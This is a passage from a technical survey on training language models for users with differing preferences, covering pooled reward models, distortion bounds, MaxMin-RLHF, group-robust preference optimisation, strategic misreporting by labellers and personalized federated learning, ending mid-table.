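*The Sign Estimator* takes the first approach. If users' deviations from the average are symmetric, the response that wins most comparisons also has the higher average utility. The method therefore trains the reward model to predict the winner of each comparison and ignores the margin. In tests on simulated users modelled on real people, which did not enforce symmetry, it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. But a small group with strong objections breaks the symmetry, so the guarantee does not hold in the offensive-response example.

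Linking even two answers from the same annotator helps. A developer who knows how often one person gives the same answer twice can estimate how much people differ and correct the fit for the curve's flattening. Shirali and colleagues add this correction to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which tunes the policy on comparisons without training a separate reward model. The correction is approximate and works less well when preferences differ widely.

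An exact method asks a representative of every user type about each pair and keeps only the unanimous answers. If the types have reward gaps g₁, …, gₙ in favour of X, the odds that a unanimous answer is for X are

exp(g₁ + … + gₙ) to 1,

because each user's odds of picking X are exp(gᵢ) to 1 and the odds multiply. The log-odds are therefore n times the average gap, which is what the developer wants. In the offensive-response example, a panel of nine typical users and one offended user would choose the inoffensive response in more than 99% of unanimous cases. But they would be unanimous only about once in 6,400 comparisons. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, no training loss of this direct kind can use the other comparisons and still be sure of finding the best policy. Their suggested way out is to fit a reward for each type, average the rewards and relabel the data,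 which requires knowing the types.

One test used Llama-3-8B and three simulated user types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Training on unanimous labels raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%, and raised DPO's from 67.4% to 71.7%.

Asking the same person the same question repeatedly also works. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, use the fact that a user who picks X with probability p has the reward gap

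log(p / (1 − p)) = Σₖ [pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ] / k, for k = 1, 2, 3, and so on.

Since pᵏ is the chance of picking X k times in a row, d answers from the user are enough to estimate the first d terms without bias. A single answer gives only the first term, p − (1 − p), which is the win margin that pooled training already uses. The omitted terms shrink exponentially as d grows, so d needs to grow in proportion to log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility that matters. No method can improve on this rate.

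The constant in that rule can be large when preferences are extreme. In the offensive-response example, the truncated sum has the right sign only when each person gives at least 51 answers, and the method assumes that people answer afresh each time instead of remembering what they said. Aiyer and Shao cite a dataset from LM Arena, a site where users compare language models, with 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, an average of fewer than three each. Because Aiyer and Shao assume nothing about how different users' utilities are related, more answers from other people cannot make up for too few from each person.

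Response times might make repeated answers from each labeller unnecessary. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, model a decision as noisy evidence that builds up until it reaches a threshold, so people with strong preferences tend to decide faster. Weighting each choice by a function of the time it took recovers the average preference, even when every labeller is anonymous and answers only once. The main version of the method assumes everyone has the same threshold. If thresholds differ, a careful reader with strong preferences could be mistaken for someone with weak ones. Standard preference datasets do not yet record response times.

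### How much average utility can pooled training lose?

Gölz and colleagues use distortion to measure how much average utility a method can lose. They scale each user's utilities to between 0 and 1, and assume a user picks x over y with probability σ(b · (u(x) − u(y))). The larger b is, the more reliably people choose what they prefer. A method's distortion, as before, is the best achievable average utility divided by the average it delivers, with any KL limit applying to both. They take the worst case over populations, assuming unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 2 means users may get only half the average utility they could have had.

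If each user gives one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(b/2) · (1 + e^(−b)) / (1 − e^(−b)),

which is close to b/2 when b is large. If people pick a worthless response over an ideal one 1% of the time, b is about 4.6 and the limit is 2.34.

The proof uses a population in which comparisons give no information about which response is best. At b = 4.6, suppose 19% of users get a utility of 1 from one special response and 0 from all the others. The remaining 81% get 0 from the special response and 0.1 from each of the others. The special response has an average utility of 0.19, against 0.08 for each of the others. But every pair of responses splits the vote almost evenly, and adjusting the group sizes slightly makes the split exact.

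| Method | No limit on distance from the reference model | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least about b/2 | At least about b/2 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | About b/2 | About b/2 |
| Reward model plus tuning, or DPO | Between about b and a multiple of b² | Can grow exponentially with b, or without limit |

Nash learning matches the lower limit exactly. Standard preference tuning does worse, especially when the policy must stay close to a reference model. Gölz and colleagues show why with an example of three responses, P, Q and R. Most users like R best, give P a small utility of 1/b and get nothing from Q. A tiny minority wants only Q. The reference model almost never produces R, so in practice the tuned policy must choose between P and Q. But almost all comparisons involve R, so the rewards of P and Q depend on how often each beats R.

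At b = 4.6, a minority of 4% is enough to give Q a higher reward than P, although P's average utility is about five times as high. P beats R in 4.6% of comparisons and Q beats R in 4.9%, with the minority supplying about four-fifths of Q's wins. The tuned policy therefore gives Q nearly every time. The distortion can have no upper limit if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently. These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how standard tuning performs when the compared responses come from the reference model itself, which would rule out this mismatch.

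### Low average utility and unfairness to a minority

In the example with P, Q and R, the 4% minority gets what it wants and the other 96% lose out, so high distortion doesn't imply that a minority has lost out. A minority can also lose out without high distortion. In the 90/10 population, when everyone's preferences are equally strong, always giving X maximises average utility, but the 10% who want Y never get it.

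Pooled training can even lower average utility while helping the worst-served users. Shirali and colleagues describe three equally common types of reader. The first values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values the short summary at 4, the medium one at 1 and the long one at 0. The third values the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33 and the medium one only 1, but readers prefer the medium one in 50.3% of comparisons with either, so it gets the highest fitted reward. If utilities are comparable between people, the medium summary is also the best choice by the max-min standard, because everyone gets 1, whereas either alternative leaves two of the three types with 0.

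Methods that protect the average need a separate guarantee for minorities. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that Nash learning's guarantee covers the whole population but not the groups within it. Their alternative achieves the same optimal distortion limit for every group on a list drawn up in advance, even if the groups overlap. Each group's distortion is measured by comparing its average utility with what the best single policy for that group would provide. In a test using people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. The method gives different responses to different groups, so the system needs information about which groups a user belongs to when it answers.

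## Does training for the worst-served group protect it?

Training for the worst-served group can protect it, but only if the system can tell who belongs to the group and has enough data to learn what its members want. Two methods from 2024 applied this training to language models, and both improved results for the worst-served group in their first tests. In later experiments, the protection was weakest for very small groups, which may need it most.

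### MaxMin-RLHF step by step

Chakraborty and colleagues, who proved that a single pooled reward must fail a distinctive group, proposed a remedy called MaxMin-RLHF, a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The method needs a record of who made each choice, but not group labels. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. An expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm then matches each labeller with the reward model that makes their recorded choices most probable, retrains each model on its labellers' choices, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

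Weak evidence about a labeller adds up quickly. If one reward model gives each of a labeller's ten choices a probability of 0.6 and another gives each 0.4, the ten choices together are about 58 times more likely under the first model.

The policy is then trained to maximise

min over groups u of E[rᵤ(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

In each round, the system estimates every group's average reward under the current policy and picks the group with the lowest. It then updates the policy to raise that group's reward, less the KL penalty, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Suppose one group values answer X at 1 and Y at 0, and another values them the other way round. If the policy gives X 90% of the time, the group that wants Y gets an average reward of only 0.1, so training moves the policy towards Y. Once the policy gives Y more than half the time,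 the other group is worse off, and training moves the policy back towards X. The policy settles near an even split, whatever the sizes of the groups.

In a small experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the preference data favoured film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% favoured short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was a fairly easy case, because one review can satisfy both groups.

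The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, and 60 training users simulated by GPT-4, 30 in each of two groups. After four rounds of EM, every user was in the right cluster. For the three pairs of opposed tastes, the MaxMin policies beat the starting model in 55% to 58% of comparisons for one group and 56% to 60% for the other. Policies trained on a pooled reward with equal numbers from each group did 1 to 2 percentage points worse for one group and 2 to 8 points worse for the other. With 50 test prompts, the standard error of each win rate is about 7 points, so these differences are suggestive at best. MaxMin looks much better against pooled rewards trained on a ten-to-one split, but its own reward models appear to have been trained on equal numbers from each group, so the experiment doesn't show how well MaxMin protects a group that supplies little data.

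The clustering can also miss a small group, because EM fits the clusters to everyone's choices as a whole. Suppose 990 of 1,000 labellers choose answers with tables 95% of the time, while the other ten choose plain text 95% of the time. On a separate question about tone, half of the 990 choose the formal answer 90% of the time, the other half choose it 70% of the time, and the ten choose it 80% of the time. With two reward models, giving the ten their own model raises the expected log-likelihood over a single shared model by about 26 each time everyone answers both questions. Splitting the 990 by tone raises it by about 32. The tone split therefore fits better, but it puts the ten in a cluster with labellers who mostly choose tables, so the max-min step can't protect them as a separate group.

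### Raising the weight of badly served groups

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply a similar idea to DPO, which needs no separate reward model. They abbreviate their method as GRPO, which more often stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization, an unrelated reinforcement learning algorithm in which a "group" is a set of responses to the same prompt.

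Their method minimises the largest of the groups' average DPO losses. It does this by giving each group g a weight α_g, with the weights adding up to one, and raising the weights of groups with high losses. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a comparison at random. It comes from group g with probability N_g/N, where N_g is the group's number of comparisons and N is the total.
2. Compute the policy's loss ℓ on that comparison and multiply α_g by exp(η · ℓ · N/N_g), where η is a step size.
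3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to one.
4. Update the policy on the comparison, scaling the update by α_g · N/N_g.

The factor N/N_g makes up for small groups being drawn less often. If two groups start with equal weights and their losses stay at 0.7 and 0.5, then with η = 0.1 the weights after 50 steps will typically be about 73% and 27%. Ramesh and colleagues prove that after T steps the expected worst-group loss is within a constant times 1/√T of the lowest achievable. The proof requires a convex loss, which they have when they tune only the last layer of the model. The proof applies only to loss on the training data, so it doesn't guarantee good results for new members of a group.

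Unlike MaxMin-RLHF, Ramesh and colleagues' method adds the group's label to the prompt, so the policy can give different answers to groups that want opposite things. Ramesh and colleagues prove that the ideal policy has the same form under their worst-group objective as under the ordinary one, with each group getting its own best policy. The group weights therefore matter only because real models have limited capacity, data and training time. But the system needs each user's group label when it answers.

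In 2024, Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-2B with survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using 309 to 712 questions per country. On average over five runs, the method reduced the worst country's loss, raised the lowest accuracy and narrowed the gap between countries. Training put more weight on groups 2 and 5. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, these are Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data, so a group can be badly served for reasons other than a shortage of data. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the base model already handled these two groups poorly.

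The experiment treated each country's most popular answer as its preferred one, so someone who disagreed with most of their compatriots had no influence. Evaluations that average scores within each group can also hide poor results for such people. *APPA* (2026), which presents a federated method, has this problem because it reports the lowest of the groups' average scores.

Ramesh and colleagues found little advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are equally hard to learn. They also warn that focusing on the worst group can harm the average, and offer a compromise that minimises

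(1 − χ) · (weighted average of the groups' losses) + χ · (largest group loss).

Setting χ = 0 gives ordinary training on the average, and χ = 1 gives worst-group training. With χ = 0.5 and five groups weighted equally in the average, the worst group can receive at most 60% of the total weight, and every group keeps at least 10%. They leave open how to choose χ.

In the ten-user example, policy A gives nine users 0.9 and one user 0.1, while policy B gives everyone 0.7. When this mixture is applied to individual users' utilities, it scores B higher once χ exceeds 1/6. If A gave 99 users 0.9 and one user 0.1, the threshold would be about 0.24, and it never rises above 0.25 however many well-served users there are. A fixed χ of 0.3 therefore protects the badly served user in a population of any size, which no fixed finite value of a can do in Park and colleagues' family Mₐ.

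The mixture has a different weakness. Suppose an eleventh user gets 0.05 under both policies. The minimum is then 0.05 either way, so the mixture prefers A at every χ below 1, and the user with 0.1 is no longer protected. Max-min training has the same problem, because it may put all its weight on a group that no policy can help. Leximin avoids this by comparing the next-worst-off users when the minimums are tied.

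### When the worst-off group has the least data

Worst-group training depends most on the reward of the worst-served group, which may be its least accurate estimate. If a group supplies 1% of 10,000 comparisons, MaxMin-RLHF has only 100 comparisons to learn that group's reward from. Estimation error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so the minority's error would be about ten times the majority's. The policy step then optimizes heavily for a reward that partly misrepresents what the group wants.

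Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) showed this in *SharedRep-RLHF* by rerunning the film-review experiment with smaller minorities. The minority's score under MaxMin-RLHF fell as its share of the data shrank, and the minority needed about 20% of the data to score roughly as well as the majority.

To remedy this, they build the groups' rewards from a shared linear representation with K features and give each group, instead of each user, its own head. If both groups like short answers, the majority's data can help the system learn what counts as short, and the minority's data only has to show how much the minority cares about brevity. Policy training still targets the group with the lowest estimated reward, but subtracts a penalty for uncertainty.

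Mukherjee and colleagues support the design with an estimation bound that depends on the size of the whole dataset. But with two groups and K of at least 2, the shared design can reproduce any pair of separate linear rewards, so it doesn't force the groups' rewards to have anything in common. Any gain in that setting probably comes from how training arrives at the weights.

They tested the method with two groups on two main tasks:

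- **Film reviews (IMDb), K = 2.** The majority wanted short reviews. The minority's score gave 70% of the weight to positive sentiment and 30% to brevity.
- **School mathematics problems (GSM8K), K = 16.** Both groups gave 20% of the weight to correct answers. The majority gave the other 80% to brevity, and the minority gave it to step-by-step explanation in a Socratic style.

The table shows the minority's average score. The last row is a benchmark, a max-min policy trained on the true rewards, which assumes we know exactly what each group wants.

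| Minority's share of data | IMDb, MaxMin | IMDb, SharedRep | GSM8K, MaxMin | GSM8K, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| True rewards | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

On film reviews, sharing helped at every minority size. With a 1% minority, it closed about 44% of the gap between MaxMin and the benchmark. On mathematics problems, sharing helped a great deal when the minority was small, but MaxMin did better when the minority was 15% or 20%. A plausible reason is that a group with enough data of its own gains little from sharing and may lose some of what makes its preferences distinctive.

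Lack of data doesn't explain the whole pattern. On mathematics problems, MaxMin did better with a 1% minority than with 5% or 10%, and SharedRep scored lower at 20% than at 1%. These reversals are much larger than the reported margins of error, which are at most 0.004 on this task, so the margins may not include variation between training runs. Repeating the whole training process several times would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

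The groups were also simulated, and the algorithm knew in advance which group had made each choice. A real minority may be harder to identify, and its members may disagree with one another. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also uses controlled data and fixed clusters, and leaves tests on production data to future work.

### Identifying the worst-off group

Worst-group training can also go wrong by picking the wrong group to help. Mukherjee and colleagues prove a bound on how many comparisons are enough to find a nearly optimal max-min policy with high probability. The bound has two parts. The first is the usual number of comparisons for learning rewards accurately, which grows as 1/ε² for a permitted error of ε. The second is the number for identifying the worst-off group, which grows as 1/Δ⁴, apart from logarithmic factors, where Δ is the smallest gap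 between that group and any other. Halving the gap therefore multiplies the second part by about 16.

The gap is a difference in entropy, which measures how evenly a group's ideal policy spreads its answers. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that the group with the lowest reward is the one whose ideal policy has the highest entropy, but this can't be true in general. Suppose Ann's group values two answers at 10 and 9, while Ben's group values them at 3 and 0. Ben's group has the lower reward under every policy. But with β = 1 and a reference model that gives both answers equally often, the ideal policy for Ben's group splits them 95 to 5. The ideal policy for Ann's group splits them 73 to 27, so it has the higher entropy. The result therefore needs a further condition on how the groups' rewards are related.

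Even with that condition, 1/Δ⁴ describes a sufficient number of comparisons, and fewer might be enough. A developer may not need to identify the worst-off group. If the system estimates every group's average reward to within ε under every policy, its estimate of the minimum is also within ε. The policy with the highest estimated minimum is then at most 2ε worse than the true best, even if the system misidentifies the worst-off group. When two groups are almost equally badly off, confusing them has little effect on the minimum. Estimating a small group's reward accurately is still hard.

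Comparing rewards between groups also requires a zero point for each group's reward, which preference data cannot supply. The conference version, *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026), acknowledges this and relies on linear rewards to make the comparison well defined. But adding the same fixed vector to every response's features can shift groups' rewards by different amounts without changing any predicted choices. Which group counts as worst off may therefore depend on an arbitrary property of the embedding. Comparing the groups' alignment gaps would avoid this, because the shifts cancel.

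### The cost to everyone else

Critics of the max-min objective say it can make most users worse off to help a few. The loss to the majority seemed small in Chakraborty and colleagues' larger experiment, where its win rate under MaxMin was at most about one point below its best under any pooled reward. *FinRegQA-EU* (2026) likewise reports that Group DRO, the method Ramesh and colleagues adapted for preferences, greatly improves accuracy for the worst group with little loss in average accuracy.

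That second finding may not carry over to conflicting preferences. Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) is best known from image classification, where each picture has a correct label and one classifier could be right for everyone. When 90% of users want X and 10% want Y, no single answer suits everyone. If each user values their preferred answer at 1 and the other at 0, always giving X produces a mean utility of 0.9. The max-min policy gives each answer half the time, which lowers the mean to 0.5. It still splits the answers evenly when the minority is only 1%, so out of every 100 users, 99 each lose half their utility so that one can gain half.

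The majority's loss is easier to defend when the minority has a serious need than when it has a mild preference about style. A developer can limit that loss by adjusting the parameter χ, although with only two possible answers the policy can change abruptly at a single value of χ. In the 90/10 example, the policy that maximizes the mixture of mean and minimum always gives X when χ is below 4/9 and splits the answers evenly when χ is above it. Giving the policy information about which group a user belongs to avoids much of the conflict, because each group can then have its own answer.

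### Groups with noisy choices

A group may have a high loss because its members' choices are inconsistent, not because the policy serves them badly. Suppose members of one group pick their favourite 95% of the time and members of another do so 70% of the time. Even a perfect model would have an average loss of about 0.20 on the consistent group and 0.61 on the noisy one. With Ramesh and colleagues' update and η = 0.1, two groups that start with equal weights would typically reach weights of about 2% and 98% after 100 steps, although further training could not reduce the noisy group's loss. The worst-group objective would also stay the same if the consistent group's loss rose from 0.20 to 0.60.

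MaxMin-RLHF can have a similar problem. The fitted reward gap is about 2.9 for the consistent group and 0.85 for the noisy one. Suppose the groups want opposite answers and the developer sets the value of each group's less preferred answer to zero. Without the KL penalty, the max-min policy would give the noisy group's favourite about 78% of the time, because its members appear to gain less from each favourable answer. If they are inconsistent because they don't care much, this gives them far too much influence.

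*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) tested how label noise affects Group DRO in image classification. It used Waterbirds, a dataset in which a classifier must tell waterbirds from landbirds against misleading backgrounds. Flipping 30% of the labels at random cut the worst group's accuracy from 90.6% to 52.2%, close to chance. Preference data are different because a disputed choice may reflect a real difference in taste, but Group DRO has no obvious way to distinguish such disagreement from error.

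Researchers have proposed several responses:

- **Training against bad labels.** *TPO* (2026) trains a policy for the worst plausible labels within each group as well as for the worst mixture of groups.
- **Proving robustness.** Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, give an efficient algorithm whose worst-group performance stays within a constant factor of the best possible under arbitrary label noise. Their proof covers a single artificial neuron, which is a long way from a language model.
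- **Limiting memorisation.** Extra weight on a small group can make a model memorise its few examples. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes strong regularisation and early stopping as the usual safeguards for Group DRO.

A more direct solution would subtract the lowest loss that any model could achieve on each group. The noisy group's 0.61 and the consistent group's 0.20 would both become zero, and training would focus on mistakes it could fix. But that lowest loss is difficult to estimate for a small group, so the shortage of data would still be a problem.

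### Labellers who misreport

Protecting whoever seems worst off gives people a reason to misrepresent what they want. In the earlier example from Park and colleagues, everyone but one dissenter reports (0.2, 0.8) for two answers, and the dissenter believes (0.6, 0.4). If everyone reports honestly, the minimum rule gives (1/3, 2/3) after rescaling.

The dissenter can't raise the minimum for the first answer above 0.2, but can lower the minimum for the second. If the dissenter reports x for the second answer, the first answer's share becomes

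0.2 / (0.2 + x).

Setting this equal to 0.6 gives x = 2/15. The dissenter moves the outcome from (1/3, 2/3) to exactly (0.6, 0.4) by reporting (13/15, 2/15). Reporting 0.01 for the second answer would push the first answer's share to 95%. Under a simple average of 100 labellers' reports, even reporting complete certainty would raise the first answer's share only from 20.4% to 20.8%.

The others can retaliate. If one of them responds to the dissenter's false report by claiming (0.02, 0.98), the first answer's share falls to 13%. Each side then has a reason to exaggerate further, and the outcome depends on who is willing to report the more extreme number.

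In MaxMin-RLHF, a group with strong preferences could also gain by pretending to be indecisive, if the developer fixes the zero point as in the example with the noisy group. There, the group that seemed to care less got its favourite 78% of the time. Both tricks exploit a rule that gives the most influence to whoever looks worst off.

Park and colleagues suggest that a government could impose their proposed charges on labellers through taxes, or a company could do so by adjusting labellers' pay. But an honest labeller with unusual opinions may also have to pay, which could discourage the users the max-min objective is supposed to protect.

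Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that labellers can sometimes gain by lying under both MaxMin-RLHF and a method that maximises average utility, so neither method is strategyproof. In the worst case, a single dishonest labeller can make the averaging method's policy almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

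Complete protection against lying can also greatly reduce average utility. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k labellers can end up with only 1/k of the best possible average utility. The proof uses a classic result from voting theory that such a method must either follow one fixed labeller or always choose between the same two options.

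They propose a method that is approximately strategyproof if policies can vary each feature independently. It estimates every labeller's reward weights, takes the median for each feature and makes a cautious allowance for estimation error. A median is hard to manipulate because one extreme report barely moves it. If nine labellers put a weight of +1 on length and one puts −1, the median is +1 whether the tenth is lying or sincerely prefers short answers. The median is therefore a poor way to protect an atypical user. An honest outlier and a skilled liar can submit identical comparisons, so a rule that uses only those comparisons must treat them the same.

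## How far can a user's preferences lie from the shared representation?

Neither fair weighting nor more comparisons from a user can help if that user cares about something the shared features omit. Whether the user should share a model depends on how much the features omit and how well a model trained only on the user's own data would serve them.

### Three sources of error

In a linear reward model, let bᵢ be the d weights that turn the language model's vector e(x, y) into user i's true reward, and let A be the d-by-k matrix of shared features that training would find with unlimited data from this population. Each user's weights then split into a part that A can express and a remainder, bᵢ = Awᵢ + δᵢ. With limited data, training finds estimates Â and ŵᵢ, and the total error is

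bᵢ − Âŵᵢ = (A − Â)wᵢ + Â(wᵢ − ŵᵢ) + δᵢ.

The term (A − Â)wᵢ is error in the shared features, which shrinks as the users together supply more data. The term Â(wᵢ − ŵᵢ) is error in the user head, which shrinks as this user supplies more data. The remainder δᵢ is the user's divergence, which would stay the same size even with unlimited data. Once a developer freezes the features, further comparisons from one user reduce only the error in that user's head. Park and colleagues assume that divergence is zero, so the bounds they prove contain only feature error and head error.

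### A pair the model always ranks wrongly

Suppose d = 3, and the three axes are a response's length, its formality and how well a screen reader can handle it. The shared features cover length and formality. A blind user has true weights (0.6, 0, 0.8), so he likes longer answers but cares more about accessibility. He compares two responses whose difference is (0.5, 0, −1), which means that the first is somewhat longer and much less accessible. His true reward gap is

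0.6 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.5,

so he prefers the second response. The closest that any head on the shared features can come to his weights is (0.6, 0), which gives a gap of 0.6 × 0.5 = +0.3. The model therefore ranks the pair the wrong way round, and it will do so for ever while the features stay fixed.

The mistake grows when a developer tunes a policy on this reward. If β = 0.1 and the reference model produces both responses equally often, the tuned policy gives him the less accessible response 95% of the time. A policy tuned on his true reward would give it less than 1% of the time.

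The model misranks about 30% of pairs for this user if differences between responses are independent, normally distributed and equally large on all three axes. Under those assumptions, the share of misranked pairs is the angle between his true weights and the fitted ones, here 53 degrees, divided by 180 degrees. A Bradley–Terry fit would also shrink his weight on length from 0.6 to about 0.54, because the model leaves out accessibility and treats its effect on his choices as noise, but this doesn't change any rankings.

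The features can sometimes partly capture a preference about something they omit. If longer responses in his comparisons usually contain more tables, a low weight on length will partly capture his dislike of tables. A least-squares fit gives length a weight of 0.6 + 0.8ρ for him, where ρ is the correlation between length and accessibility. When ρ is below −0.75, this weight is negative and the model ranks the example pair correctly, but it also prefers the shorter of two equally accessible responses, which is wrong for him.

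### Why training drops a lone user's axis

Suppose the blind user is one of 100 users. The other 99 care only about length and formality, and their unit weight vectors are spread evenly across the directions between those two axes. Their squared weights add up to 49.5 on length and 49.5 on formality. The blind user adds 0.36 to the total for length and contributes the only squared weight on accessibility, 0.64.

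If k = 2, training that minimises the total squared error in users' weights has to drop one direction. Dropping accessibility adds about 0.64 to the error, while dropping formality would add 49.5, which is 77 times as much. His weights still tilt the best length feature towards accessibility by about half a degree, which changes his predicted gap from 0.300 to 0.298. The tilt would grow if more users had his weights, but at least 34 of the 100 users would have to share them before the model ranked his pair correctly.

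Setting k = 3 would solve the problem if the data had no noise. With real data, a developer has to decide whether a weak third direction reflects someone's preferences or chance. Tian, Gu and Feng (2023), in *Learning from Similar Linear Representations*, propose keeping the directions in which users' weights vary more strongly than a threshold. To measure this, they fit each user separately, put the fitted weights side by side in a matrix, and use a singular value decomposition. The threshold allows for noise, which falls as users supply more data, and for a small share of unreliable users.

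With the constants from the experiments, the blind user's axis would pass the threshold only after every user had supplied roughly 3,000 comparisons. If d were 4,096 instead of 3, each user would need to supply well over a million. These figures are rough, but they show why raising k may not help a lone user, whose preferences are hard to distinguish from noise when a method analyzes everyone's data together.

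The user diversity condition rules out such an axis, because it requires users' average squared weight in every direction of the representation to be at least some fixed fraction of 1/k. In the example, that average is 0.0064 on the accessibility axis, while 1/k is 0.33. The average falls towards zero as the number of typical users grows, so the axis eventually fails the condition for any fixed fraction. A theory that covers this user has to allow for divergence or treat him as an outlier.

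### One model for everyone or one for each user

The simplest alternative to sharing is to train a separate model on each user's data alone. In *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021) compare this with FedAvg, which trains one model for all clients. They measure both by a client's excess risk, the expected loss of the client's model on new data minus the lowest expected loss any model could achieve for that client.

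Suppose there are n clients with m examples each, and R measures how far the clients' ideal parameters lie from their average. Chen and colleagues prove that, up to constants,

- FedAvg has an excess risk of at most 1/(nm) + R²,
- purely local training has an excess risk of at most 1/m, and
- no algorithm can guarantee less than 1/(nm) + min(R², 1/m) on the hardest problem.

FedAvg reduces noise by using everyone's data, but it gives every client the same parameters, which adds an error of about R². Local training avoids that error but has only m examples to average out the noise. FedAvg is therefore minimax optimal when R² is below about 1/m, and local training is minimax optimal above that threshold. In the logistic regression problems that Chen and colleagues use for their lower bound, the threshold also grows in proportion to the number of parameters. For a head with 8 weights and 225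 comparisons, the threshold would be about 8/225, or 0.036, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.19 from the average head.

The theorem has one version for the average excess risk and another for each client's excess risk, and R is defined differently in each. In the first, R² is the mean squared distance of clients' ideal parameters from their average. In the second, R² must be at least as large as every client's squared distance, so the most atypical client determines it. Chen and colleagues point out that a bound on the average only loosely limits any one client's excess risk. If clients have equal amounts of data, one client's excess risk could be n times the average.

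The two versions can lead to different choices of method for the same clients. Suppose 100 clients each estimate a single number from m = 50 measurements with noise of variance 1. The true value is 0 for 99 clients and 1 for the other. The mean squared distance of the true values from their average is 0.0099, which is below 1/m = 0.02, so FedAvg is the better choice under the version for average risk. The largest squared distance is 0.98, which is above 0.02, so local training is the better choice under the version for each client. The table shows the expected squared errors.

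| Method | Each typical client | Atypical client | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.0003 | 0.98 | 0.010 |
| Local training | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Local estimates moved 16% of the way to the average | 0.014 | 0.039 | 0.014 |
| Better of FedAvg and local training for each client | 0.0003 | 0.02 | 0.0005 |

Compared with local training, FedAvg halves the average error but makes the atypical client's error 49 times as large. Local training protects that client, but every other client's error is then more than 60 times what it would be under FedAvg.

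Chen and colleagues suggest running both methods and deploying the one with the lower test error. If a developer compares average test errors, the atypical client gets FedAvg. Comparing test errors separately for each client would give the last row of the table, if every client has enough spare data for a reliable test. They also warn that their definition of optimality ignores constant factors, so a more sophisticated method could do better than either in practice. The journal version, *Minimax Estimation for Personalized Federated Learning* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), calls the result an "approximate alternative" and adds that FedAvg followed by local fine-tuning is also minimax optimal under extra conditions.

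A compromise is to train a separate model for each client while penalising its distance from a global model. Chen and colleagues conjectured that this approach is also optimal, and Yu, He and colleagues (2024) proved it in *Understanding the Statistical Accuracy-Communication Trade-off in Personalized Federated Learning with Minimax Guarantees*. They add (λ/2)·‖wᵢ − w‖² to each client's loss, where wᵢ holds the client's parameters and w holds the global ones. With a suitable λ, every client's expected squared error is at most a constant times 1/(nm) + min(R², 1/m).

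This covers every client, but R must again be large enough for the most atypical one, and all clients share one λ. In the third row of the table, for example, moving every estimate 16% of the way towards the average doubles the atypical client's error but removes only about 30% of everyone else's error.

A system that knew which clients were similar could avoid this trade-off. In *Minimax Excess Risk of First-Order Methods for Statistical Learning with Data-Dependent Oracles*, Scaman, Even and colleagues (2024) consider a target client that can weight each client's data differently. Their bound is the sum of a noise term, which is small when the weight is spread over many clients, and the squared distance between the target's data distribution and the weighted mixture. In the example, a typical client would spread the weight over the 99 typical clients, and the atypical client would use only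 its own data. Choosing these weights requires knowing how far apart the clients' distributions are, which is hard for a client with little data to learn. Scaman and colleagues don't establish whether any method could beat this bound.

Clients can also have something to learn from each other when R is large. If one user likes long answers as much as another dislikes them, their heads average to zero, and both are far from that average. The averaged head would be useless to both users, but either user's data can help the system learn a feature for length. The threshold theorem depends only on the distance between clients' parameters, so it can't account for this shared structure.

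### Similar but unequal representations

Tian and colleagues measure similarity between users by giving each user their own k-dimensional space of features and finding a central space as close as possible to all of them. Excluding outliers, h is the sine of the largest angle between any user's space and the central one. It ranges from 0, when all the spaces are identical, to 1, when some user's space contains a direction at right angles to the central space. When k = 1, each space is a line, and two users with exactly opposite preferences lie on the same line, so h = 0.

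In the three-axis example, the blind user's weights make a 53-degree angle (sine 0.8) with the plane of length and formality. Counting him among the similar users puts the best central space halfway between his space and everyone else's, which gives h = 0.45. Treating him as an outlier gives h = 0 for the other 99.

The table shows bounds on the distance between a user's true and estimated weights. ε is the proportion of users who are outliers, and each bound holds with high probability for every other user. The formulas assume that users' weight vectors have lengths of about 1, and they omit constants and logarithmic factors. In the last three rows, the bound is √(d/m) whenever that is smaller than the formula shown.

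| Method | Bound on a user's error |
|---|---|
| Learning alone | √(d/m) |
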